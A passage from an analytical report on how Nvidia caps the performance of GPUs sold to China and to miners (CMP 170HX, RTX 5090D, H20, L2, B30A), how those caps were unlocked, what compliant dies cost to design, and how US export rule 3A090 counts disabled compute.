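When niconiconi used separate multiply and add instructions instead, the speed rose to 6.3 teraflops. This is half of 12.6, but it is actually the full rate for those instructions. An FMA counts as two operations and a separate multiply or add counts as one, so the maximum without FMA is half as high. Nvidia had apparently left the separate instructions alone. (niconiconi thought some restriction remained, but had counted twice as many arithmetic units as the card has.)

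For some programs, avoiding FMA removed most of the disadvantage. A fluid simulation that niconiconi tested sped up from 2,276 to 7,681 million cell updates per second, or 90% of an A100's speed. But many programs rely on prebuilt libraries full of FMA instructions, and replacing those instructions can change how results are rounded. Avoiding FMA also did not help with 64-bit arithmetic, which ran at 0.18 teraflops with FMA and 0.09 without. Nvidia must have slowed all the card's 64-bit arithmetic, not just FMA.

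Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, measured how this affected language models. The card had only 8 GB of usable memory, so Xing chose a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. To estimate an unrestricted card's speed, Xing scaled down an A100's measured speed by the number of SMs for processing prompts and by memory bandwidth for generating text.

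Even without FMA, the card processed prompts at only 14% to 45% of the estimated speed, probably because the programs couldn't use its tensor cores. It generated text at 39% to 78% of the estimated speed, so a limit that removed 97% of its FMA performance slowed text generation by as little as 22%. The smaller slowdown makes sense, since Nvidia had left the card's memory bandwidth intact for mining.

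Avoiding FMA mostly helped quantised models, whose parameters are compressed to a few bits each. The most heavily compressed version processed prompts 2.3 times as fast as before. Models with 16-bit or 32-bit parameters ran no faster. PyTorch, a framework that many AI developers use, reached only about 6.3 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, although other benchmarks got much closer to the card's theoretical maximum of 50.

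In 2023 niconiconi considered it unlikely that anyone would remove the limits by modifying the firmware, because Nvidia signs it. In a narrow sense that was right. Pry's software attack didn't need a forged signature, because the flaw was in firmware that Nvidia had signed. A July 2026 benchmark in the forum thread *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* gives the results for cards unlocked in this way. Combined with niconiconi's figures, they show how much more this recovered than avoiding FMA did:

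| Measure | As sold | Without FMA | Unlocked in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic (teraflops) | 0.39 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 64-bit arithmetic (teraflops) | 0.18 | 0.09 | 11.6 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (teraflops) | 42 | 42 | 163 |
| Usable memory (GB) | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Active SMs | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The large jump in 16-bit arithmetic comes from the tensor cores. The 64-bit result probably does too, since the ordinary 64-bit units could reach only about 6.3 teraflops. Eight-bit arithmetic stayed slow on the unlocked cards, at 44 trillion operations per second. An A100 runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so 70 SMs should reach about 400 trillion, roughly nine times the measured speed.

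Nvidia's limits also reduced the cards' power use. In standard stress tests, a card rated at 250 watts drew only 60 to 75 watts, and niconiconi at first suspected a hardware fault. The unlocked cards reached 254 watts.

This software unlock was large enough to cross an export threshold. Without its tensor cores, the card has a theoretical 50.5 teraflops at 16 bits, which is a TPP of about 808, half the lowest threshold in 3A090. With the tensor cores at full speed, its TPP is about 3,240 and, with a die of 826 square millimetres, its performance density is about 3.9. A data-centre chip with those figures would fall under 3A090.b.

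Nvidia had enforced other limits on the card in hardware, and those were harder to remove. According to niconiconi, a setting in the chip or firmware held each lane of the card's connection to the host computer to a low speed, and the circuit board lacked parts that 12 of the 16 lanes needed. Software can't add those parts, and the cards in the July benchmark still had connections of only about 1 GB/s. Eight of them nevertheless ran GLM-5.2, a language model with 744 billion parameters, at 30 tokens per second. Each card ran a different group of the model's layers, which requires relatively little communication.

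The memory limit was mostly in software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reports that usable capacity rose from 8 to 64 GB on one version of the card and from 10 to 40 GB on another without hardware modification. Kate needed a hardware attack to reach 80 GB and to restore the missing SMs. Ernicke's *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* reports that each card could take between one and 48 hours of repeated attempts.

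Second-hand prices suggest how much buyers valued the unlock. According to Xing, the card sold for $4,000 to $5,000 in 2021 and for $400 to $500 in China by late 2023. In 2026, sellers were asking $100 to $200 until news of the unlock spread, then prices passed $1,000, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000*. Not every card will deliver 64 GB. Digital Citizen considers 32 to 40 GB more reliable, although all eight cards in the July benchmark passed a full memory test at 64 GB.

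### The RTX 5090D

Nvidia changed its approach between the RTX 4090D and the RTX 5090D. It had made the earlier card by disabling SMs, but the 5090D has all 170 of the RTX 5090's SMs. TechNode (2025) lists Nvidia's specifications at launch:

| Specification | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores | 21,760 | 21,760 |
| Boost clock | 2.41 GHz | 2.41 GHz |
| Memory | 32 GB, 512-bit | 32 GB, 512-bit |
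| Ray tracing (teraflops) | 318 | 318 |
| AI TOPS | 3,352 | 2,375 |

Halving the AI TOPS to remove sparsity and multiplying by four bits gives the 5090D a TPP of 4,750, only 50 points below the limit, and the RTX 5090 a TPP of 6,704. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, which 3DTested also carries, gives the same TPP for the 5090D. (Its headline puts the cut at almost 23%, but the published figures work out to 29%.)

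Nvidia had to slow 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, because any one of them at full speed would have given a TPP of about 6,700. It could leave ordinary 32-bit arithmetic at full speed, because 21,760 cores at 2.41 GHz reach about 105 teraflops, or a TPP of only 3,360. Games rely heavily on 32-bit arithmetic, so the 5090D can comply without becoming a much slower gaming card.

When the card launched, Nvidia had not explained how it enforced the lower rate. HWCooling reported that a leaker on the Chinese hardware forum Chiphell had said before the launch that the RTX 5090 and 5090D would have identical hardware, with no tensor cores disabled. The published figures fit that claim fairly well. The 5090 has four tensor cores in each SM, or 680 in total, and at 2.41 GHz each core performs almost exactly 1,024 dense 4-bit operations per cycle. The same calculation for the 5090D gives about 725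 operations per core per cycle.

Nvidia's other instruction limits are simple fractions. The RTX 2080 Ti's is a half, the mining card's is one thirty-second and the H20's tensor rate is about a quarter of the H100's. The 5090D's 71% looks more like a figure Nvidia chose to land just under 4,800. The firmware might lower the clock to about 1.71 GHz whenever the tensor cores are busy, or make them pause for part of the time. Either would produce Nvidia's figure, but so would a hardware limit adjustable in fine steps, so we can't tell from the arithmetic whether firmware or hardware sets the limit.

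Some better-known claims about the card came from one Chiphell user, Omonob, before it went on sale:

- The card locks itself after three seconds when it detects certain AI workloads or cryptocurrency mining.
- Owners can't raise its power limit.
- It won't work together with other GPUs.

None of these appears in the specifications Nvidia published, and the news reports about them are unclear on the details. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks*, working from a machine translation, interpreted the three-second lock as a cut in the card's power and speed. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* reported that the lock stops the workload from running. It also reported that the lock responds to AI inference but apparently does not respond to generative AI. These claims are hard to reconcile, since inference means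 running a trained model, which is what generative AI does. The detection might cover only certain programs, or the translation may be wrong.

A three-second lock also can't explain the 2,375 AI TOPS by itself. If the card ran at full speed until the lock engaged, its peak would still be 3,352. The lower figure therefore suggests a constant limit, with the lock, if it exists, as an additional measure. Anyone with a 5090D could check by running one large matrix multiplication repeatedly and recording the speed every second. A constant limit would hold the speed at about 71% of an RTX 5090's from the start, while a lock would cause a sudden drop.

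Omonob's post is weak evidence for how retail cards behave, because the user may have had a pre-release card or driver, and Nvidia can change either before launch. But Nvidia had plausible reasons for the other two restrictions. According to Tom's Hardware, owners of the RTX 4090D could raise its power limit to as much as 600 watts and recover performance by overclocking. The 5090D has even less room under the threshold. If its tensor rate rises with the clock, an increase of only about 25 MHz would push its TPP past 4,800.

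Blocking multi-GPU use would have a different purpose, because 3A090 no longer limits links between chips. The 5090D, like the RTX Pro 5500, would probably fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia designed or marketed it for data centres, and a card that can't be used with others is easier to present as a gaming product.

Removing the RTX 5090D's constant limit completely would raise tensor performance by up to 41%. Every unit involved should work, because Nvidia already sells the card with all of them running. Training, image generation and long-prompt processing would benefit most. Text generation for a single user would hardly change, because the 5090D already has the RTX 5090's full memory bandwidth. Nvidia reduced the bandwidth only on the later RTX 5090D V2.

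### Updates and owners who refuse them

Vendors can repair a software cap after a sale more easily than any other kind. If a researcher finds a flaw, the vendor can correct the firmware or driver. If the government lowers a threshold, the vendor could tighten the limit on cards already sold. It can't do either for an SM that someone has restored through a faulty fuse circuit, or for a memory channel that a workshop has rewired.

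Getting owners to install the update is difficult. A vendor can include it in a driver that new games or AI software require. It can also prevent owners from going back to older firmware, for example by recording the minimum permitted version in fuses. It can ship new cards with the corrected firmware and give them a new device ID so that old drivers don't recognise them. These measures work well for cards sold in the future, but they do little about existing cards whose owners have decided not to update.

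A GPU doesn't need an internet connection to run, so an owner can keep it on a private network with a driver that is known to work. Data-centre operators often stay on one tested version for long periods anyway. Intel had the same problem with its Alder Lake update.

An owner who refuses updates misses security fixes, and new AI software may eventually need a newer driver. These drawbacks matter less to a company that writes its own software or wants to run one model for a long time. Owners of unlocked cards don't always have to refuse updates. The mining cards in the July 2026 benchmark ran driver version 610.43.02, much newer than the 570.86.16 that Xing had used the year before. But the benchmark came only about a month after Pry described the flaw, so Nvidia had had little time to respond.

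Some flaws also can't be fixed by an update. The program that first checks the firmware is part of the die, so correcting a mistake in it normally requires a new version of the chip. An update can't delete old signed files from other people's computers either. Any surviving copy of a driver without the limit will work as long as the card accepts its signature.

To close these gaps, a vendor could combine the cap with remote attestation, in which a chip proves to a distant server which firmware it is running, or make the card stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence over the internet. With a licence requirement, a network fault could shut down legitimate customers' GPUs, and Chinese buyers in particular may not want an American company to be able to shut theirs down.

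Updates also create a risk, as driver 470.05 showed. Nvidia has to keep the 5090D's limit in every driver and firmware file it signs for the card, including test versions not meant for wide release. An attacker who obtained one signed file without the limit could use it on every card that still accepts that file.

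## Using a smaller die or a separate design

A vendor can also leave out the extra circuits, so a buyer has little or nothing to unlock. It can design a new die that stays under the threshold, sell a smaller die it already makes for other products, or put fewer dies in each package.

Nvidia's L2, a data-centre card for China, uses a small die from the company's ordinary range, and its proposed B30A is reportedly a one-die version of an existing two-die chip. Nvidia doesn't appear to have designed a new die just to meet an export threshold, probably because that would be expensive and slow.

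### What a new die requires

The Republic of Agora (2025) lists the main stages of chip design, starting with specification and architecture. To remove SMs from the GH100 design, engineers would have to rearrange the remaining blocks and reroute the wires between them. They would then verify the new layout, mostly in simulation, because fixing a mistake in finished silicon usually means making new masks.

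Masks are the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. The shapes are so small that they print with distortions, so software has to adjust the patterns in advance. For the most advanced processes, preparing a set of masks takes two to three months, according to *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for an AI chip. The factory then needs about three months to make the chips. The total is close to the six months that a Reuters story carried by Republic World (2025) gives for a typical tape-out.

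When the first chips come back, engineers test them under extreme working conditions, and customers try them in servers. The first version rarely goes into production, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer*, and each revision adds months. In one especially slow case, Intel began testing the first chips of its Ice Lake server processor in late 2018 but did not launch it until April 2021, after many revisions (SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* (2022)). A smaller version of a working GPU should need fewer revisions, since its SMs are already known to work.

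Chip design can now be quick. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out on Jalapeño, a chip for running language models (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI believes this is the fastest cycle for an advanced high-performance chip, and its own AI models sped up parts of the work. The nine months may leave out some earlier work, because Republic World reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was already finalising an in-house chip.

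A separate chip takes fifteen months, nine to design and six to manufacture, if it needs no revisions. A vendor that started in October 2022, when BIS published its first thresholds, would have had chips in January 2024, two months after the second set took effect. By contrast, Nvidia had samples of the H20 about three weeks after BIS announced the second set.

The usual cost estimates come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS):

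| Process | IBS estimate of design cost |
|---|---|
| 7 nm | $217 million |
| 5 nm | $416 million |
| 3 nm | up to $590 million |
| 2 nm | $725 million |

The first three figures come from ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes*, which describes them as maximums. The last, from Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*, includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification.

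These estimates are shaky, and IBS's own have changed. In 2018 it put the cost of designing a 5 nm chip at $542 million, about 30% above its later figure. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* argues that if the 2018 number were right, companies would be making only two or three such chips. Still, other sources agree on the order of magnitude for a large new chip. SemiAnalysis estimates hundreds of millions of dollars for the design and tens of millions for each set of masks. TechRadar's *Nvidia, look away! OpenAI is almost ready to deliver first prototype* cites a Reuters estimate that OpenAI's first chip could have cost more than $500 million to design.

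Designing a smaller version of an existing GPU would cost Nvidia less than designing a new chip, because it already has the streaming multiprocessor (SM) design and most of the software. Software makes up 43% of the IBS estimate of design costs at 2 nm.

### Comparing the cost with a partly disabled die

*Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a model of chip costs, separates one-time engineering costs from the recurring cost of making each chip. A new, smaller die adds to the one-time cost but uses less silicon per chip, so it pays off only above a certain volume:

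Break-even volume = one-time cost of the new die ÷ saving per chip

The calculation below compares the H20's GH100 die with two hypothetical replacements. It makes four assumptions:

- A wafer costs $20,000. This is the estimate for a 3 nm process in Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*. The GH100's older process probably costs less, which would make the savings smaller.
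- Every die on the wafer is good enough to sell, because both designs have spare cores.
- Memory, packaging and testing cost the same for each chip.
- The one-time cost is either $100 million, a guess for a design that reuses most of Nvidia's existing work, or the full $416 million that IBS gives for 5 nm.

| Die | Dies per wafer | Cost per die | Saving per chip | Break-even at $100 million | Break-even at $416 million |
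|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH100, 814 mm² | 63 | $317 | | | |
| New die, 740 mm² | 71 | $282 | $35 | 2.9 million chips | 11.9 million chips |
| New die, 400 mm² | 143 | $140 | $177 | 565,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |

The 740-square-millimetre die is about the smallest that could have the H20's TPP of 2,368 and still pass the density test. It would save so little silicon that Nvidia would need to sell millions of chips to recover even the lower design cost, and known orders for the H20 total about one million.

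The 400-square-millimetre die might pay off at that volume if it were cheap to design. But it would stay outside 3A090 only if its TPP were below 1,600, about a third less than the H20's. An H20 costs $12,000 to $15,000, so a saving of $177 is at most 1.5% of the price. Buyers would surely want a bigger discount for a third less compute.

The comparison changes if Nvidia is short of wafers, because every healthy GH100 die in an H20 could then have gone into an H100. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) points out that downgraded chips compete with the best ones for wafers, memory and packaging. (IFP, the Institute for Progress, is a US think tank that opposes these sales.) Switching to the 400-square-millimetre die would free a little over half a GH100 die per chip. If Nvidia could earn an extra $10,000 on each GH100 die freed, a $416 million design would pay for itself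 after about 75,000 of the smaller chips.

However, a spare die is only worth that much if Nvidia also has memory and packaging for it. The H20 and H100 both use CoWoS, a scarce type of packaging that joins a die to its HBM. In November 2023, Patel and colleagues expected the H20 to prolong the CoWoS shortage. A smaller die with HBM would also need CoWoS, so designing one would have done little to ease the shortage.

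### Designs made for the thresholds

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) studied how good a compliant chip a vendor could design from scratch. They identified the chip features that the rules limit, varied the design within those limits, and estimated how fast each version would run large language models.

The best designs improved prefill (processing the prompt) by 4% and decoding (generating text) by 27% over "a restricted device baseline", which appears to mean a chip that the rules restrict. If so, a well-designed compliant chip could run language models slightly better than one that needs a licence.

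The gap between the two results makes sense because 3A090 limits compute but not memory bandwidth. The results come from simulated designs for one kind of work, so they are weak evidence of how well such a chip would train models.

Ning and Wentzlaff also suggest tightening the rules by limiting particular architectural features as well as compute. Chips with the same theoretical compute can run a real workload at very different speeds, and combining the two kinds of limit narrowed that spread by up to 42.4 times. They argue that regulators could use such limits to define gaming chips that are inherently poor at AI, instead of relying on whether the vendor markets a chip for data centres.

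Chip designers normally try to get the most performance from the least area, because silicon costs money. The density test in the current rules instead favors extra area. A related thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), calls the regulations counterintuitive for this kind of reason, and the trade site Evertiq expected them to push chip makers toward larger dies.

### The L2, the L20 and the density rule

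Nvidia announced the L2 alongside the H20 and the L20. The L2 uses the AD104, a die of about 294 square millimetres that Nvidia also sells in consumer graphics cards and in the L4, a small data-centre card. Nvidia therefore didn't need new masks, and it could spread the die's design cost over all these products. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for chips made of several dies, finds that this kind of reuse matters most at low volumes, where one-time costs make up more of the cost of each chip.

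Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans* lists the L2 at 193 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

TPP = 193 × 8 = 1,544

Performance density = 1,544 ÷ 294 ≈ 5.3

A density of 5.3 is well above the 3.2 limit for data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. Nvidia's L2 stays outside 3A090 only because its TPP is below 1,600, where density doesn't count. At a TPP of 1,600, only 3.6% higher, it would fall under 3A090.b. To go past 1,600 without a licence, the chip would need at least 500 square millimetres of silicon.

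The ordinary L4 shows how much the die area matters. Nvidia rates it at about 242 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives almost the same TPP as the L20, the cut-down card with the much larger AD102 die:

| Card | Die area | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 294 mm² | 1,544 | 5.3 | 300 GB/s | Outside 3A090 |
| L4 | 294 mm² | 1,936 | 6.6 | 300 GB/s | 3A090.a |
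| L20 | 609 mm² | 1,912 | 3.14 | 864 GB/s | Outside 3A090 |

The L4 falls into the strictest category of 3A090, while the L20 needs no licence under that rule. Yet the L20's memory is nearly three times as fast, which makes it the better card for running language models.

Some penalty for small dies was deliberate. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says BIS aimed the density test at chips that are small but as efficient as the best large ones. The L4 fits that description poorly, since its density is only a third of the H100's. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* pointed out in October 2023 that the rules blocked even this modest card. It also predicted that no compliant hardware could efficiently run large transformers, the usual type of language model, but the H20 disproved that within weeks.

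The L2 is only partly an example of leaving circuits out, because Nvidia also had to slow the AD104. Its tensor performance and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic are both about 20% lower than the L4's, so Nvidia must have enabled fewer SMs or lowered the clock speed. Unlike on the H20, it doesn't seem to have slowed the tensor cores separately. If it lowered the clock speed, an owner might recover the difference by raising it, provided the firmware allows that.

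Unlocking the smaller die would still recover much less performance. The L20's die reaches a TPP of 5,285 in the RTX 4090, about 3,400 more than in the L20. The L2's die, with all 60 SMs running at the RTX 4070 Ti's rated 2.61 GHz, reaches about 2,570, only 1,000 more than in the L2. Chinese buyers also have little reason to unlock an L2, because they can buy the faster RTX 4070 Ti, which uses the same die. 3A090 doesn't cover the RTX 4070 Ti, because it is a consumer card with a TPP below 4,800.

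### The B30A

Nvidia's B300 contains two large dies and eight stacks of HBM. The B30A would reportedly have one die and four stacks, giving it about half the performance. Its memory capacity would be 144 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market*. The article also mentions an earlier rumour of a similar chip for the general market, the B300A. If the B30A uses the same die as the B300, Nvidia would need a new package but no new masks for the processor.

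Unlike the H20 and L2, the B30A would exceed the thresholds. The Tom's Hardware article repeats a report that it would stay within them, but the performance figures rule that out. IFP estimates that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20, which implies a TPP above 28,000, about six times the 4,800 limit. (IFP says 18 times the thresholds, which fits the lowest TPP threshold, 1,600.) A single die can't be much larger than 858 square millimetres, so the performance density would be at least 33, against a limit of 5.92.

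Halving the number of dies halves TPP but leaves performance density roughly unchanged, because the area falls too. IFP expects Nvidia to charge half as much for the B30A as for the B300, which would keep the price per unit of performance about the same. A buyer could replace each B300 with two B30As. IFP estimates that a training cluster of B30As would cost about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same peak compute and memory bandwidth. No one could restore the missing die, but leaving it out would do little to limit what a company with enough money could build.

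In August 2025 President Trump said he might allow a Blackwell chip (the B300's generation) with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. At the end of October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had no current plans to sell one in China but hoped to "someday" (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chief Still Hopes to Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2025)). A week later, Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) relayed a report by The Information that the White House had told other agencies it would not permit B30A sales. Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers. It was also changing the design in the hope that the government would reconsider, according to Pakistan Today's *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips*.

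The government doesn't appear to have approved the B30A since. Liu reported in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that US rules still barred sales of the B300 to China in October 2026. Chinese companies' huge orders for the RTX Pro 5500, a far weaker card, also suggest they can't legally buy a B30A.

The January 2026 rule would not help the reported version of the B30A either. It allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000, so Nvidia would have to cut the B30A's compute by at least a quarter. Eligibility also depends on a chip's US sales (Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules*), so a design made only for China would not qualify.

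### What a buyer can still do

If a chip is made without certain circuits, its owner can't switch them on later. Attacks like Kate's work because the SMs are already on the die, with power, wiring and a connection to the rest of the chip. Neither firmware nor a workshop can add an SM to a finished die. Adding a missing second die is no easier, because the connections between dies inside a package are much too fine to solder by hand.

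Even a chip designed to meet an export threshold would probably have a few disabled SMs, because the vendor would want spares to cover manufacturing flaws. Nvidia disables six of the 80 SMs on each B200 die. If a compliant chip had the same proportion of spares and all of them worked, an owner who defeated its fuses would gain about 8% more SMs.

Overclocking works on any chip whose firmware permits it, but the gains are limited. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and higher speeds usually need more voltage. If voltage must rise in proportion to clock speed, running 20% faster takes about 73% more power. The RTX 4090D, which has a large cooler, gained about 9% in graphics tests when overclocked. The L2 is a thin, single-slot card, so it probably can't remove as much extra heat.

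Buyers can get around the limit without modifying the chips by buying more of them. About ten L2s match the peak compute of one H100 and have nearly as much total memory bandwidth. But L2s have no NVLink, and each exchanges data over a PCIe connection of 64 GB/s in both directions combined, compared with the H100's 900 GB/s. This connection is too slow for efficient tensor parallelism. The slow connection matters less if each card can work on its own, for example by running a small model that fits in the L2's 24 GB of memory.

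Fast links make combining many weaker chips much more effective. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its Ascend 910C chips into one system. Each chip has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the system has five times as many chips as Nvidia's comparable system, so its total performance is higher (SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*). The H20 would suit a similar system better than the L2, because Nvidia kept the H20's NVLink at full speed.

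Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) notes that BIS meant the density test to discourage buyers from combining many smaller chips. A buyer can still combine any number of L2s, however, because their TPP is below 1,600. Each L2 needs its own board, memory, power supply and server slot, and the cost of these is the main limit on the system's size.

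## How the law treats a cap that could be lifted

Most of Nvidia's compliant parts contain circuits that would exceed an export threshold if they all ran at full speed. Whether such a part needs a licence therefore depends partly on whether the law counts circuits that the vendor has switched off or slowed down. The US entry for AI chips, 3A090, has never been clear on this for compute. Its first version included wording on links that someone could speed up again, but BIS removed it after a year.

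### "Programmable to have"

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the controlled transfer rate, if their compute was also over the limit. So a vendor could not avoid the rule by slowing the links with a setting that the customer could change back.

A month later, Nvidia described the A800 in almost the same words. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip*, a spokesperson said the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The Express Tribune carried the same statement, which Nvidia had also given to Reuters. Nvidia was evidently responding to the rule's wording, and it did not explain what kept the extra links disabled.

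If blown fuses disable the links, the statement is true in the ordinary sense. If signed firmware disables them, Nvidia could write a file that turns them back on, and the rule didn't specify whether a change that only the vendor can make would count. It also didn't cover a researcher later finding a way around the fuses, as Kate did on a card with the A800's die. BIS does not appear to have challenged the A800 on these grounds, so the meaning of the phrase remains untested.

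BIS may have written "programmable to have" with field-programmable logic devices in mind, rather than capped GPUs. The entry also covered these devices, whose circuits the customer configures after buying them. One commenter told BIS that programmable chips have no inherent ability to calculate or communicate, so the phrase would be a natural way to describe their speed.

The phrase applied only to the transfer rate. For compute, BIS used the highest rate theoretically possible "when all processing elements are operating simultaneously", and assumed that rate was the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

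### What the 2023 text counts

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the transfer rate from entry 3A090, along with the phrase "programmable to have". In the same document, BIS told a commenter that it "retains this parameter", but the revised entry contains no transfer rate, so the reply is probably left over from an earlier draft. The less restrictive entry 3A991.p still has a transfer-rate test, but without the wording about programming.

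For compute, the 2023 text still combines the maximum rate "theoretically possible" with the assumption that the manufacturer's highest claim is that maximum.

On one reading, the datasheet settles the matter, and a disabled SM counts for nothing. On the other, the datasheet is only a starting point, and a disabled SM counts because it is still physically on the chip. The difference is large for the parts Nvidia has sold in China:

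| Part | TPP as sold | TPP with the whole die at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | about 17,300 |
| L20 | 1,912 | about 5,900 |
| L2 | 1,544 | about 2,600 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | about 5,900 |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | about 7,600 |

The last column assumes that every SM works and runs at the clock speed and tensor rate of an unrestricted product with the same die. On those figures, all five parts would fall under 3A090.a.

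BIS's conduct strongly supports the first reading. Nvidia sold the H20 openly until April 2025, when the government stopped the sales with an individual notice about memory and link bandwidth. If dormant SMs counted toward TPP, the H20 would have needed a licence from the start, even without the notice.

The RTX 5090D fits the first reading less well than the H20 does. Its tensor cores may be physically identical to those of the RTX 5090, so a rate 41% higher is "theoretically possible" in an obvious sense. The card probably stays outside 3A090 because Nvidia claims only the lower figure. But a vendor couldn't safely rely on a figure it knew to be false, because US export rules also forbid misleading statements to BIS.

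BIS's published guidance doesn't resolve how to count units disabled by fuses or slowed by firmware. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), the answers on chip parameters cover only die area. Exporters must count the whole logic die, including any memory built into it, and every logic die in a stack, but not HBM.

When an exporter has to notify BIS before a shipment, BIS asks for the chip's TPP, its performance density and documents showing how the vendor designs and markets the chip, but not how many units are disabled or what keeps them off. A vendor in doubt could ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but there seems to be no published opinion on disabled units.

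### Frequency changers and controls on the key

Export law already has a way to deal with equipment that could run faster than it does. One example is the frequency changer, which controls the speed of an electric motor by changing the frequency of its power supply. Factories use them widely, but fast ones can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so governments restrict their export. Many frequency changers could run faster than their software allows.

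The United States controls the means of lifting that limit. The entry reproduced in Base's *ECCN 3D202* covers software and "encryption keys/codes" designed to "enhance or release" an uncontrolled device's performance to the controlled level. According to Base, that level starts at 600 hertz for devices with an output of at least 40 volt-amperes.

The European Union's list divides the same control into two entries, 3D225 for software and 3E225 for codes and keys. It exempts a limited device only if lifting the limit requires one of those controlled items or sending the device back to its original manufacturer, so a limit that the owner can remove with an ordinary setting doesn't qualify.

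KEB, which makes frequency changers, tells customers that a device needs EU export authorisation if its software can raise the operating frequency above 600 hertz and the device still works, even if the customer doesn't plan to use those frequencies.

A similar rule for accelerators would treat caps differently depending on how an owner could lift them. If someone could restore an RTX 5090D to full speed by changing a setting, the card would count as a full-speed card. If the change required firmware signed by Nvidia, Nvidia could still sell the card freely but would need a licence to send the firmware to China. A driver like 470.05, which accidentally removed Nvidia's mining limit, would become a controlled item.

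The rule would not fully cover physical attacks. The US and EU entries cover software, codes and keys, but Kate's attack also needed equipment to disturb the chip's power supply. A rule for accelerators would have to cover such equipment too, much of which has ordinary uses in electronics laboratories.

### Encryption and the security of the lock

The encryption controls cover a situation closer to that of a chip whose cap looks secure when the vendor sells it but might be lifted later. Vendors often sell equipment with strong encryption switched off and later supply a key that turns it on. Under the regulations, this is "cryptographic activation" if the manufacturer's mechanism ties the key to one device or one customer.

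The main encryption entry, 5A002, covers dormant encryption unless it can be switched on only by secure cryptographic activation. The exporter must be ready to give the authorities enough technical detail to check this. BIS also controls the activation key, listing software that has "the characteristics of a 'cryptographic activation token'" in 5D002.b and the matching technology in 5E002.b.

These entries don't cover keys that unlock compute. The 2023 rule added versions of them that refer to 3A090, but those still apply to tokens that activate encryption.

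Under an encryption-style rule, an accelerator's classification would depend on how well its performance cap was secured. Nvidia would have to tell BIS how it slowed the H20's tensor cores, which it has never explained publicly. The dormant performance wouldn't count if fuses set the rate and the chip read them securely, but it would count if an owner could change the rate through an unprotected register.

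Locks get weaker as people find flaws in them. The CMP 170HX, Nvidia's mining card, might well have passed a security test in 2021, but in 2026 researchers published two ways to unlock it. BIS could require a licence for new shipments after such a discovery, but that would not affect the cards already in China.

Controls on computers can also depend on what a buyer could do with a product after the sale. BIS controls electronic assemblies "capable of enhancing performance by aggregation", meaning that a buyer could combine them into a faster machine. It exempts assemblies designed for a product family whose largest configuration stays below the limit. Since BIS wrote that rule to cover what a buyer could do later, the lack of any such wording in the 2023 version of 3A090 is another reason to think that dormant compute doesn't count.

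### A test that ignores the cap

In January 2025 BIS took a different approach for chip factories and packaging companies. They can rebut the presumption that a chip is controlled by using a 30-billion-transistor test, which counts transistors in disabled SMs as well as working ones, so the vendor's choice of cap doesn't affect the result.

By this measure, the H20 and H100 are the same chip, because each has a GH100 die with 80 billion transistors. Even the L2's much smaller die has about 36 billion. At the GH100's transistor density, 30 billion transistors take up about 305 square millimetres.

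The transistor test can give the opposite result from 3A090. The invented chip with 24 of its 100 SMs running on an 800-square-millimetre die is outside 3A090 and doesn't need a licence, but at the GH100's transistor density it would have about 79 billion transistors, so the test would flag it. The compact version with the same 24 SMs on 240 square millimetres falls under 3A090.a and needs a licence, but the test would clear it because it would have only about 24 billion transistors.

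That is tolerable for a presumption, because a factory needs a quick way to spot suspicious orders and often can't tell how a customer will configure a chip. Transistor count would be a poor replacement for TPP, because Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100. BIS avoided much of this problem through the datasheet option for approved designers, which include Nvidia.

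### Who would be liable if someone unlocked a chip

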